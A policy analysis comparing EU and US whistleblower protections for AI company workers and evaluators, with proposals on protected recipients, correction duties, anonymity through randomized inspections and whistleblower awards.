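The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 required each member state to write minimum protections into its own law. It covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, contractors, job applicants, unpaid trainees, volunteers, shareholders, directors and the staff of suppliers. It also covers former workers, colleagues who help with a report, and relatives who might face retaliation because of it. A recruiter who reads an alarming email has the same protection as a safety researcher, which is not true under California's SB 53.

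The report must concern a breach of EU law in a listed field, such as product safety, consumer protection, data protection or financial services. The directive also treats conduct that follows a rule's wording but defeats its purpose as a breach. It does not cover a danger that involves no such breach, however serious. The whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true, but their motive doesn't matter.

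A whistleblower can report inside the company, to a public authority or to the public. Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. A whistleblower can instead go straight to a public authority, which must give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. The law protects a whistleblower who goes public only if they have already told an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger or that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because it is colluding with the company.

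The directive lets a company hand its internal reporting channel to an outside body, and its preamble names auditors among the possible operators. An AI company could therefore appoint its evaluator to receive reports. An employee's private message to METR, for example, would then be a protected internal report, even though it is neither a public disclosure nor a report to an authority. None of the US laws described so far offers so clear a way to protect reports to an evaluator. The drawback for the evaluator is that it would run part of the company's compliance system while also judging the company.

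### The reversed burden of proof

Under the American contributing-factor standard, the worker must show that the report played some part in the punishment. A European worker need only show that they made a protected report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had duly justified grounds for its action. If an engineer in Europe reports an unmonitored model and loses their job a month later, they don't need evidence linking the two, such as a message in which a manager complained about the report.

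This rule will sometimes count against innocent employers. In the earlier example of a safety team where most staff raise concerns, only 24% of the dismissed staff who had recently raised one were victims of retaliation. If all those concerns were protected reports, the presumption would be wrong at first in the other 76% of cases. The employer can rebut it, and holds the performance reviews and the records of how it treated other people. But managers in such a team would need good paperwork for every dismissal, and some would keep a poor researcher to avoid a lawsuit.

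Courts can order interim relief while a case is pending, and workers are entitled to full compensation under national law. Member states must also set penalties for retaliation and for trying to block a report. Workers cannot sign these rights away. They are not liable for breaking a secrecy agreement if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach they reported. The directive does not offer whistleblowers a share of fines, so it lacks the rewards that seemed to matter in American healthcare fraud cases.

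### Article 87 of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. The article took effect on August 2, 2026. Before then, someone who reported an AI company had to fit the complaint into another field, such as data protection.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act adopted in 2026, appears not to have changed that date. But it changed what people can report by postponing most duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028. Someone who works on software that ranks job applicants, for example, cannot report a breach of the postponed duties until they take effect. The amendment left in place the duties that developers of general-purpose models have had since August 2025.

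The strictest of these duties apply to developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. If the engineer's company sells a model of this size in Europe and used the monitor to reduce systemic risk, a nine-day gap in monitoring might be a breach, which the engineer could report. The company would have a better defence if the model was still in development, because the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market. It is unclear how far that exemption protects careless internal use of a model that later goes on sale.

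The AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. It has no general ban on misleading a private evaluator. If the company told METR that it monitored every model and then repeated the claim in answer to a formal request from the Commission, the engineer could report the second statement. The engineer could also report false public claims, because EU consumer law forbids misleading commercial practices and the directive covers consumer protection. This works for a claim that would influence customers, such as a promise about a chatbot's safety, but less well for a technical report that only specialists read.

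### The AI Office's reporting tool and the Code of Practice

On November 24, 2025, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the Act. People can report in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions through an encrypted mailbox. The directive treats a report to an EU body like a report to a national authority, so the tool counts as an external channel. But for the tool's first eight months, people who reported only a breach of the AI Act could not rely on Article 87.

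The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. METR describes it as an elaboration of the AI Act that explains how developers can comply. An earlier draft contained a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers. In the final text, non-retaliation is one of several examples of a "healthy risk culture", which companies that sign the safety chapter agree to promote. The example covers people who give authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true, and the listed forms of retaliation include dismissal, lawsuits and bad evaluations. Unlike the directive, it doesn't require the information to concern a breach of law.

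OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the EU's whole code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. One of the code's examples of a healthy culture is making the company's whistleblower policy readily available to staff, for instance by publishing it, but neither Google nor xAI had published theirs by June 2026. Because these are only examples, a company can leave one out and still argue that its culture is healthy. The code gives workers no right to sue. The AI Office could consider retaliation when judging whether a signatory was keeping its commitments, which might worry a company but would not restore a worker's job.

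### What a worker in San Francisco gains

Most employees of the leading AI companies work in the United States, where the directive gives them very little protection against dismissal. It does not require whistleblowers to live in Europe, but workers enforce it through national courts, which would rarely have jurisdiction over a Californian company's dismissal of someone who works in California. A Mistral engineer in Paris or an employee at an American company's Dublin office is in a far better position. Google DeepMind's London headquarters is outside the EU.

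American law may make it risky to report to the EU's AI Office. The federal immunity for revealing trade secrets would not apply, because the AI Office is neither an American government body nor an attorney. California's section 1102.5 protects reports about breaches of American law, so it would not cover a report that alleges only a breach of the AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco who wants to tell the AI Office about the unmonitored model should speak to a lawyer first and leave technical secrets out of the report. The engineer might also tell California's attorney general if the same facts seem to show a violation of SB 53.

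The engineer does gain a regulator that can impose larger fines. Under the AI Act's 3% limit, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue faces a maximum fine of $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. The AI Office can act on a tip even when it cannot protect the person who sent it.

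### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would protect AI workers nationwide. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, in any role and at a company of any size. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on May 15, 2025, with three Democrats and two other Republicans. The House version is H.R. 3460.

They could report two kinds of problem. One is an "AI security vulnerability", a failure or lapse in security that could let someone acquire a state-of-the-art AI system, by theft or otherwise. Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo closely fits this definition, since he warned OpenAI's directors that foreign actors could steal its model weights. If his account is true and the bill had been law, he could have relied on it, provided a court accepted that directors were among the people at OpenAI with authority to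 act.

The bill defines an "AI violation" as either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The worker needs only to reasonably believe that the conduct fits one of these definitions. There is no minimum number of casualties, and the danger need not come from breaking any law. The coverage of lawful conduct was a main reason 22 groups backed the bill in a letter to the responsible committee. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley quotes their argument that insiders often disclosed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

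The bill protects employees who report to a supervisor, or to anyone else working for the company who has authority to investigate or fix the problem. Employees who report only internally would therefore be protected, whereas Paul Somers, who did the same, was not protected under the Dodd-Frank Act. The bill also protects reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, and any member or committee of Congress. Under it, the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about unmonitored tests could have sent the same emails to Representative Casar and been protected. The bill does not cover reports to journalists or private evaluators. An engineer might argue that METR staff with desks at Anthropic are "working for" Anthropic and so count as internal recipients, but METR's value as an evaluator depends on its staff not working for Anthropic.

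#### Complaints, deadlines and money

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial. The bill sets an outer limit of ten years for the lawsuit, but the initial complaint would follow the procedure in the federal aviation whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days to file. A worker who relied on the ten-year limit could therefore miss the deadline for the complaint.

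The aviation law also supplies the contributing-factor standard. The bill expressly applies that standard to complaints at the Department of Labor but, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, not to lawsuits. A court would probably use it in lawsuits anyway, but a company could argue that it doesn't apply, and one more sentence in the bill would prevent that argument.

Workers who win would get their jobs back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal fees. The amount of back pay depends on whether it includes equity. For example, an engineer might earn the $557,000 a year that Ganz and Koch cite for Anthropic, half of it in equity, and be out of work for a year. Double back pay would be $557,000 if a court counted only salary and about $1.1 million if it also counted equity.

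Under the bill, no contract or company policy could waive these rights, and neither could an agreement to go to private arbitration first. OpenAI's old exit papers could not have stopped a former employee from writing to Congress about a danger, but they could still have stopped that person from criticising OpenAI in a newspaper, because the bill creates no right to speak to newspapers.

#### Where the bill stands

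The U.S. Senate referred S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. By April 2026 the bill had gone no further, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The standalone bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

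### What the bill's supporters want to change

Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but find three gaps. One is that it cancels a secrecy agreement only when a whistleblower needs to rely on the law, so an employee who is still deciding whether to speak may believe the agreement is binding and stay quiet. They cite a March report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative arm, which found that broad agreements deter people who don't know they are unenforceable. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids companies even to impose such agreements. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in its 2024 financial year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. Copying the rule into the bill would help only if some agency enforced it.

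They also want the bill to name the clawback of equity as a form of retaliation. A court might read the present wording to include clawbacks, or might treat shares in a private company as too speculative to value. Daniel Kokotajlo's nearly $2 million in equity had already vested, so it would not have been back pay, and he would have had to claim it as another kind of loss.

Their remaining objection matters most for audits. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, and many people who test AI models receive no pay from the company that built the models. METR took no fee for its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. If a METR researcher told Congress that OpenAI had misled the investigators, the bill would prohibit METR from punishing the researcher but would not prohibit OpenAI from denying METR further access.

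Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, propose covering anyone a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to any organisation that can influence the person's work through a contract. They note that Congress has had to fix a similar gap before. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley failed, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of the listed company. Grassley was one of the two senators who objected. Access is harder to protect than a job, however. A company that lets a six-week pilot expire has not obviously punished anyone, and an evaluator would struggle to show that a more favourable report would have led to a second pilot.

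Gitau and colleagues also object to "failure to appropriately respond", a phrase they call unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They fear that a worker would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by citing any response, even a cosmetic one. This may overstate the burden, since the worker needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. The two OpenAI employees could have met that test easily, because executives told them that testing had to continue as quickly as possible.

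The wording causes more trouble for the person who finds a danger first. Suppose a researcher discovers on Monday that a model gives expert help with a biological weapon and immediately tells a manager. Nobody at the company has failed to respond, because nobody else knew. If the manager fires the researcher on Tuesday, the company can argue that the report described a danger but no "AI violation". Removing the words about failing to respond, as Gitau and colleagues recommend, would solve this.

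They would also add state AI laws to the violations that workers can report. The bill covers only federal law, so it would not protect a report that a company had broken SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. The false statement to METR in the running example would therefore probably not be an "AI violation" by itself. The engineer could report the missing monitor as a failure to respond to a danger, but that argument weakens once somebody has reconnected the logging. A false claim to the public is more likely to qualify, because federal law forbids companies from deceiving consumers and investors.

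### The case against broader protection

The Institute for Law and AI favours a new federal law but takes the objections seriously. If a law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could hire a rival's engineer and receive the rival's model weights or training methods by presenting the disclosure as whistleblowing, which would give developers less reason to invest in research. Criminals or foreign governments could also learn from a published warning how to reproduce a dangerous ability.

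These are good arguments against protecting disclosures no matter who receives them, but they are much weaker against S. 1792, which would protect reports only to officials and people inside the company. They do apply to the proposal by Gitau and colleagues to protect public disclosure when other routes have failed or a serious danger is imminent. The EU already protects public disclosure in similar circumstances, but a report that a company broke a rule will usually reveal less than one that explains how a model can help make a weapon.

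The institute proposes a government office or hotline equipped to handle AI secrets, which could even be the only protected recipient. Several transport safety laws require an agency to set up a process for receiving reports. S. 1792 does not provide for such an office. It protects a whistleblower who writes to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, but few of their offices could store model weights safely. The whistleblower also has to guess which agency would understand a technical complaint. A single recipient would be safer for secrets, but a whistleblower would have no other protected recipient if that office ignored the report or answered to people who wanted it ignored. Protecting reports to both a designated office and Congress seems better.

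Trade secret law could also limit the bill's protection. S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act", and the federal immunity for revealing trade secrets applies to suspected violations of law. A researcher who sends secret test results to a senator to prove a danger that breaks no law might have neither protection. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to reports of danger. Until then, whistleblowers would be safer describing what a model can do and letting officials demand the proof.

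### The audit bills of late 2026

Three more ambitious bills would give the government power over the most capable models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The table also includes the question of whether lying to the examiner would break the existing federal law against false statements to the government, which matters to whistleblowers. The bills might add their own bans on such lies.

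| Bill and main sponsors | Who would examine the models | What sets the bill apart | Does existing law forbid lying to the examiner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Uncertain, because the examiner is private |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing a model | Uncertain, for the same reason |
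| SAFE AI Act, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Yes, if the lie is deliberate and material |

Their comparison does not mention protection for employees under any of the three. Neither does *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), in which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announces the SAFE AI outline and lists safety frameworks, incident reports and an outside check on companies' work. A summary can omit a clause that a bill contains, and FRONTIER's history gives some reason to look for one. FRONTIER grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June draft that included whistleblower protections, according to Sayidali and colleagues. But the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* describes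 FRONTIER as a reworking of only the Commerce-focused portions of that draft, so protections that workers enforce through the Department of Labor could easily have been left out.

Even groups that want strict rules treat whistleblower protections as secondary. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied organisations wrote to the Senate that the minimum they would accept included mandatory, independent audits. They listed whistleblower protections among "other important measures" that deserved attention, though they also cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason for the Senate to act. Congress could adopt both measures, and protecting employees would cost little compared with building a new regulator. An audit requirement alone would probably do more than whistleblower protections alone, because it would apply to every large developer whether or not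 anyone spoke up.

The SAFE AI Act would fit S. 1792 unusually well because its evaluators would be government officials, who are protected recipients under S. 1792. An employee could tell them directly that a model had run without a monitor. If the company had deliberately lied to the evaluators, it would have broken federal law, and the employee could report that as an "AI violation". The immunity for trade secrets would also apply, since the evaluators would be federal officials investigating a suspected violation. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private examiners, so an employee who spoke to one would be in much the same position as someone who speaks to METR today, unless the bills add the examiners to the list of protected recipients.

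None of the three would override stronger state laws. The Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that this clause made it harmful overall. Such a clause could weaken whistleblower protection without changing any whistleblower law. If it removed SB 53's ban on false statements, ordinary employees in California could no longer rely on that ban to report such statements under section 1102.5.

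Audits are likely to expand before any of these bills takes effect. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, while most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. For at least that long, employees who meet the new auditors will have to rely on state law and their companies' policies for protection.

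The table below compares the two European instruments with S. 1792. It leaves out the three audit bills because Hashim and colleagues don't describe any employee protections in them.

| Question | EU directive with Article 87 | EU Code of Practice | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in force? | Yes, for the AI Act since August 2, 2026 | Yes, for companies that signed | No |
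| Whom does it protect? | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work | People who learn of a risk through work for a signatory | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What can they report? | Breaches of the AI Act and of EU law in listed fields | Systemic risks from the company's models | Security lapses, breaches of federal law, failures to respond to serious danger |
| To whom? | The company, an authority or, under conditions, the public | Authorities | The company, agencies or Congress |
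| What is the remedy? | Presumption of retaliation, interim relief, full compensation | None for the individual | Reinstatement, double back pay, other losses and legal fees |
| A false statement to a private evaluator? | Only if it is part of another breach | Only if it concerns a systemic risk | Probably not by itself |
| A false statement to the public? | Yes, if it misleads consumers | Only if it concerns a systemic risk | Yes, if it breaks federal law |

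## Design choices: who may report what, to whom and with what protection

None of the American laws and bills described so far clearly protects an engineer who tells an evaluator that an AI company misled it. Lawmakers who want to close that gap will also have to settle several other questions. In their 2026 guide for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), Ganz and Koch recommend answers to many of them, and economists have studied those about anonymity and false reports. Australia has already enacted some of the proposals, though mainly for company auditors.

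### What a report may be about

One advantage of protecting only reports of lawbreaking is that employees and companies can look up the rule. If the law protected any claim of danger, a disagreement about a model's safety could become a legal dispute when an employee who lost the argument later got a bad performance review.

The Institute for Law and AI gives an example of what the narrow rule leaves out. A company's tests find that, after a little effort to get around its safeguards, a model gives extremely effective advice on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The company hides the finding and publishes false test results. The institute was criticising an early version of California's SB 53, but the final law still lists only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SB 53 would probably not protect a researcher who reported this company,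 and California's general statute would do so only if the researcher had reasonable cause to believe that the false results broke some other law.

Ganz and Koch would protect reports of danger to public safety, health or national security however the danger arises, with SB 53's casualty and damage thresholds as a fallback. But danger is harder to judge than lawbreaking. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Requiring the danger to be "specific", as New York and Illinois do, excludes reports based only on general pessimism about AI, but it will not settle disagreements between competent researchers.

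Breaches of a company's own safety framework are easier to establish, because the company wrote the rule. A company could well promise less if employees can hold it to every promise, but outsiders can see a published framework getting vaguer, unlike a breach that nobody reports.

A false statement to an evaluator is the easiest to check. Ganz and Koch do not list it separately, so under their proposal the engineer's protection would often depend on whether the lie was illegal. Australian law is broader and protects reports of an "improper state of affairs or circumstances". ASIC, the country's companies regulator, says in *Information Sheet 246*, a guide for auditors, that this need not involve unlawful conduct, so misleading an evaluator would plausibly qualify.

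In the running example, a colleague reconnects the logging and ends any danger, but the evaluator still believes something false. A law that explicitly protected reports of false statements to evaluators would cover the engineer without a court having to decide how dangerous the nine unmonitored days had been.

### Whether an evaluator should be a protected recipient

Under Australia's *Corporations Act 2001*, the people who can receive a protected report about a company include its officers and senior managers, its auditor, any member of the audit team, and anyone else the company authorises. An employee who reports to a junior member of the audit team therefore has the same protection as one who reports to a director. The Act was written with company auditors in mind, and an AI evaluator could be sure of qualifying as a recipient only if the company authorised it.

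The argument for protecting reports to evaluators is that they heard the false statement and can check it. A government office may have nobody who understands the complaint, so Ganz and Koch want any agency that receives AI reports to have technical experts available. Even so, they recommend protecting reports only if they go to people inside the company, public authorities or members of Congress. That list leaves out evaluators, although Ganz and Koch would protect an evaluator's staff as whistleblowers.

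The need for secrecy is the best reason for their caution. Evaluators are usually small private organisations, and attackers have targeted at least one. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole a key to its account for public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. An employee might also worry about gossip. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff.

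But a report does not have to contain the secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few members of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The engineer could tell one of these cleared auditors which model and which dates to look at, and the auditor could read the logs on the company's own systems without taking anything sensitive away. Because the company can monitor its own laptops, the first contact needs to happen in person or through a channel the company does not run.

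Lawmakers would also have to decide which evaluators can receive protected reports. Protecting reports to any outside safety group would let employees choose recipients that the company had never vetted. Protecting reports only to evaluators that already have access from the company seems better, because the company has accepted some risk with them and both it and its employees know who they are. Under such a rule, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 would have known which of their outside conversations the law protected. The rule would not help employees at a company that had no evaluator or had picked a compliant one, so employees would still need protection for reports to the authorities.

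Anthropic voluntarily encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to a company statement quoted by Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. This should make conversations with METR easier, but Anthropic can withdraw the permission at any time, and an employee punished for relying on it might have no legal claim.

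### What the auditor should do for employees

Interviews are the simplest way for an auditor to hear from people who would never file a report. In 2025 METR interviewed key Anthropic employees for its review of the company's report on sabotage risk. Interviews can help even when nobody is hiding anything. For example, METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to notice that its staff had misunderstood one another about whether its training methods might make models' reasoning harder to monitor.

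"Key employees" are people the company already expects to speak for it. An auditor who wants to find the engineer should draw names at random from the full staff list and meet them without a manager. If ten people in a department of 200 know about the unmonitored model and the auditor interviews 20 at random, the auditor has a 66% chance of meeting at least one of the ten. The auditor can ask each interviewee whether the company has told evaluators anything false or incomplete. An engineer who would never have volunteered the fact now has to lie to keep it hidden. If half of those who know would answer honestly, the chance of discovery is about 40%, and the interviews would take perhaps 20 hours. The company may fairly object that auditors will collect rumours this way, so auditors should treat the answers as leads to check.

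A hotline run by the auditor has the advantage that no manager could read or bury the reports. One objection is that employees would send it everything, including pay disputes and harassment complaints, and the auditor would become a contractor for the company it is supposed to judge. Limiting the hotline to reports about statements the company has made to the auditor would avoid most of these problems. Employees who are unsure whether they have anything to report can already use AIWI's Third Opinion service to question independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information.

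Australia's law is weak on what happens after a report. It forbids auditors to reveal a whistleblower's identity or harm them, but ASIC acknowledges that the law prescribes no particular way of handling the report. External auditors must separately notify ASIC of certain kinds of misconduct, including misconduct they learn of from a whistleblower. Ganz and Koch say the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the belief that nothing will happen, and they want authorities to meet deadlines like the EU's. But the EU allows three months for feedback, and an embedded assessor on a six-week pilot would have left by then. A better rule for short engagements would require the assessor to look into every report before publishing, and to state in its findings how many reports it had received and how many it could not resolve.

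Sometimes the whistleblower will work for the auditor. METR has said that concern about future access affected some of its judgement calls during the Hugging Face investigation, and one of its researchers could conceivably have thought it had conceded too much. Ganz and Koch would extend protection to organisations that assess critical AI risks and to their employees. Protection can depend on the auditor's legal form. As of 2024, Australia's large accounting firms were partnerships, which the Corporations Act did not treat as regulated entities, so people reporting misconduct at those firms had weaker protection than those reporting it at the companies the firms audited.

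Employment law cannot stop a company from replacing an evaluator it dislikes, but financial regulation offers a model for a partial remedy. When a listed US company changes its auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and describe certain recent disagreements with the old auditor. The old auditor must write a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar requirement for AI companies would prevent them from dropping an evaluator quietly, though it would not restore the evaluator's access.

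### A duty to correct statements

After its 2023 crash, Cruise had no process for telling a regulator that an earlier account was incomplete, and none of the AI laws described so far clearly requires a company to correct what it told an evaluator. Securities law has a limited precedent. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), a US appeals court accepted that a company must correct a factual statement to investors if it learns the statement was wrong when made, but rejected a duty to update statements that later events had made misleading. An AI company would need both duties, because an outdated claim about monitoring misleads an evaluator as much as one that was false from the start.

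The main difficulty is that many statements are too vague to correct. As Cotra puts it, companies are "not in the business of making structured, standardized claims" about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Nobody can say, for example, when a commitment to responsible development became untrue. A duty that covered everything a company says would also encourage it to say less.

The duty could instead apply to a short list of factual assurances that the evaluator asks for. METR has already used such a checklist in reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. A named employee would be responsible for each item, such as "automated monitors cover every internally deployed model". If that employee learned that an important item was false, the company would have perhaps five working days to tell everyone who had received it.

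Lawmakers would also have to define when the company "learns" something. If only the chief executive's knowledge counts, staff can protect the company by not telling the chief executive. If any employee's knowledge counts, the company may miss the deadline before anyone who can act hears of the problem. Counting the deadline from when a report reaches a manager, the hotline or the person responsible for the assurance is a reasonable compromise, and it would give the engineer's report a definite legal effect.

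### Anonymity when only a few people know

When only a few people know a fact, acting on a report of it can expose the whistleblower, as in the earlier example of an assessor who asks OpenAI to confirm an engineer's account. Removing the engineer's name from the report does not help much. Under Australian law, an auditor who receives a report may have to withhold the whistleblower's identity even from the partner in charge of the audit, and must take reasonable steps to disguise the source when investigating.

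Named reports let investigators ask better questions. They can also make retaliation easier to prove, because a worker who sues usually has to show that the employer knew or suspected who had reported. But many people will report only if they expect to stay anonymous, so it is worth finding ways to act on their reports without exposing them.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models whistleblowing as a game with three players. A manager may misbehave, an employee sees it, and an outsider decides whether to intervene. The manager can threaten to punish the employee if the outsider intervenes. This threat is very effective when the outsider always acts on reports and never acts without one, because any intervention then proves that the employee talked. The solution is to let intervention depend only partly on reports.

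Take an auditor who oversees 200 teams, of which 5%, or ten, produce a report. The auditor inspects 60% of the teams with a report and 10% of the rest, which means six teams from the first group and 19 from the second. Of the 25 inspected teams, six had a reporter, or 24%. Without the random inspections it would be 100%. In general, if a share *ρ* of teams produce a report, and the auditor inspects a share *h* of those teams and a share *l* of the others, the chance that an inspected team had a reporter is

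*ρh* ÷ (*ρh* + (1 − *ρ*)*l*)

For a given *ρ*, the reporters' protection depends only on the ratio of *h* to *l*. An auditor who is unwilling to ignore four reports in ten can inspect every team with a report and protect the reporters just as well by also inspecting about a sixth of the teams without one. This requires more inspections, as the table shows.

| Inspected, with a report | Inspected, without a report | Total inspections | Reports checked, of 10 | Chance that an inspected team had a reporter |
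|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 60% | 10% | 25 | 6 | 24% |
| 100% | 10% | 29 | 10 | 34% |
| 100% | 17% | 42 | 10 | 24% |

Random inspections also weaken the threat of retaliation. Under the 60% and 10% rule, a manager who punished someone after every inspection would punish a team with no reporter 76% of the time and lose good staff needlessly. An employee who stays silent still faces a 10% chance of an inspection and the punishment that follows. Reporting raises that chance by 50 percentage points, compared with 100 if auditors inspected after every report and at no other time.

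An AI evaluator would have to make its inspections look alike. If it asks most teams for three months of monitoring logs but asks the engineer's team for nine particular days, it exposes the engineer as the source. If a company has only one monitoring team, the evaluator can't randomise across teams, but it could still vary the dates and subjects it checks. Evaluators would also need the right to choose what they inspect, which OpenAI has not given its assessors. If a report concerns an immediate danger, the evaluator should act on it at once and accept that the reporter may need legal protection instead of anonymity.

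Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested a related idea in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, a phone survey of 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer about harassment by their supervisors. For some workers, the survey system recorded a random share of "no" answers as "yes", so anyone accused of complaining could blame the system. After correcting for the added answers, reports of sexual harassment rose from 1.8% with direct questions to 7.7%, and reports of physical harassment from 1.5% to 5.7%, according to VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023). Spending more time building trust with the workers had no statistically significant effect. Only 8% of the teams with one report of sexual harassment had a second, so a rule that required two witnesses would have missed most cases.

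An evaluator could ask 200 staff whether they know of a false statement to evaluators, and have the survey system change 20% of the "no" answers to "yes". If ten people truthfully answer "yes", the system changes 38 of the other 190 answers, for a total of 48. The system records how many answers it changed, so the evaluator can subtract 38 and learn that ten people know something. A manager who obtained the list could be only 21% sure that any given "yes" was real. The evaluator would know to keep looking, but not what the false statement was. The company could not fairly discipline anyone based on these answers, and VoxDev suggests using them only for mild measures, such as training or a closer review.

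The evidence is about harassment in a factory, and AI researchers may respond differently. It is also uncertain whether random inspections alone encourage people to report. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Muço (2019) set out to study this with random audits, which in theory give whistleblowers deniability and a better chance of being heard.

### Paying for reports

The economics of paying whistleblowers a share of penalties, as the Dodd-Frank Act does, are simple. Let *F* be the penalty, *s* the whistleblower's share and *p* the chance that a report leads to the penalty. Let *L* be what the whistleblower would lose through retaliation, and *r* the added chance of suffering it. Someone who cared only about money would report if

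*p* × *s* × *F* > *r* × *L*

California pays no awards under SB 53, and its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would make adequate ones hard to fund. A 30% share would be $300,000, which has an expected value of $60,000 if the chance of success is 20%. An engineer who earns $557,000 a year and sees a 20% chance of losing two years' pay faces an expected loss of about $223,000. The penalty would have to be about $3.7 million for the expected award to match that loss. Better compensation for retaliation would reduce the loss, *L*, and might be a cheaper solution than larger awards. Ganz and Koch take this approach, asking lawmakers to name lost equity explicitly in the remedies and to send fines for retaliation to the person harmed, but they propose no awards for the report itself.

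Paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty also rewards waiting. An engineer who reports a disconnected monitor on the first day may prevent any violation and so earn nothing, while one who waits until the company has misled three evaluators could claim a share of three penalties. Paying only the first person to report discourages waiting when several people know, because each risks losing the award to a colleague. It also discourages them from leaving the report to someone else, but it does not help when only one person knows. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, but in AI safety a late report may be useless, so a fixed payment for each confirmed report would make more sense than a share of the penalty.

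Awards may also attract weak reports. Suppose an office can investigate 50 reports a year. Without awards, it receives 40, of which 20 are right, and it confirms all 20. With awards, it receives 200, of which 50 are right. If it cannot tell which are promising, it picks 50 at random and confirms only 12 or 13, even though more people have told the truth. Awards did not seem to attract weak lawsuits in American healthcare, perhaps because whistleblowers there generally need a lawyer willing to take the case. An AI programme without such a filter should hire investigators before it advertises awards.

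Financial rewards can also discourage people from reporting. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole argued in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2005) that a reward can discourage a good deed by making others doubt the motive. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk to keep his freedom to speak, and people might have given his warnings less weight if he had stood to gain that much from them.

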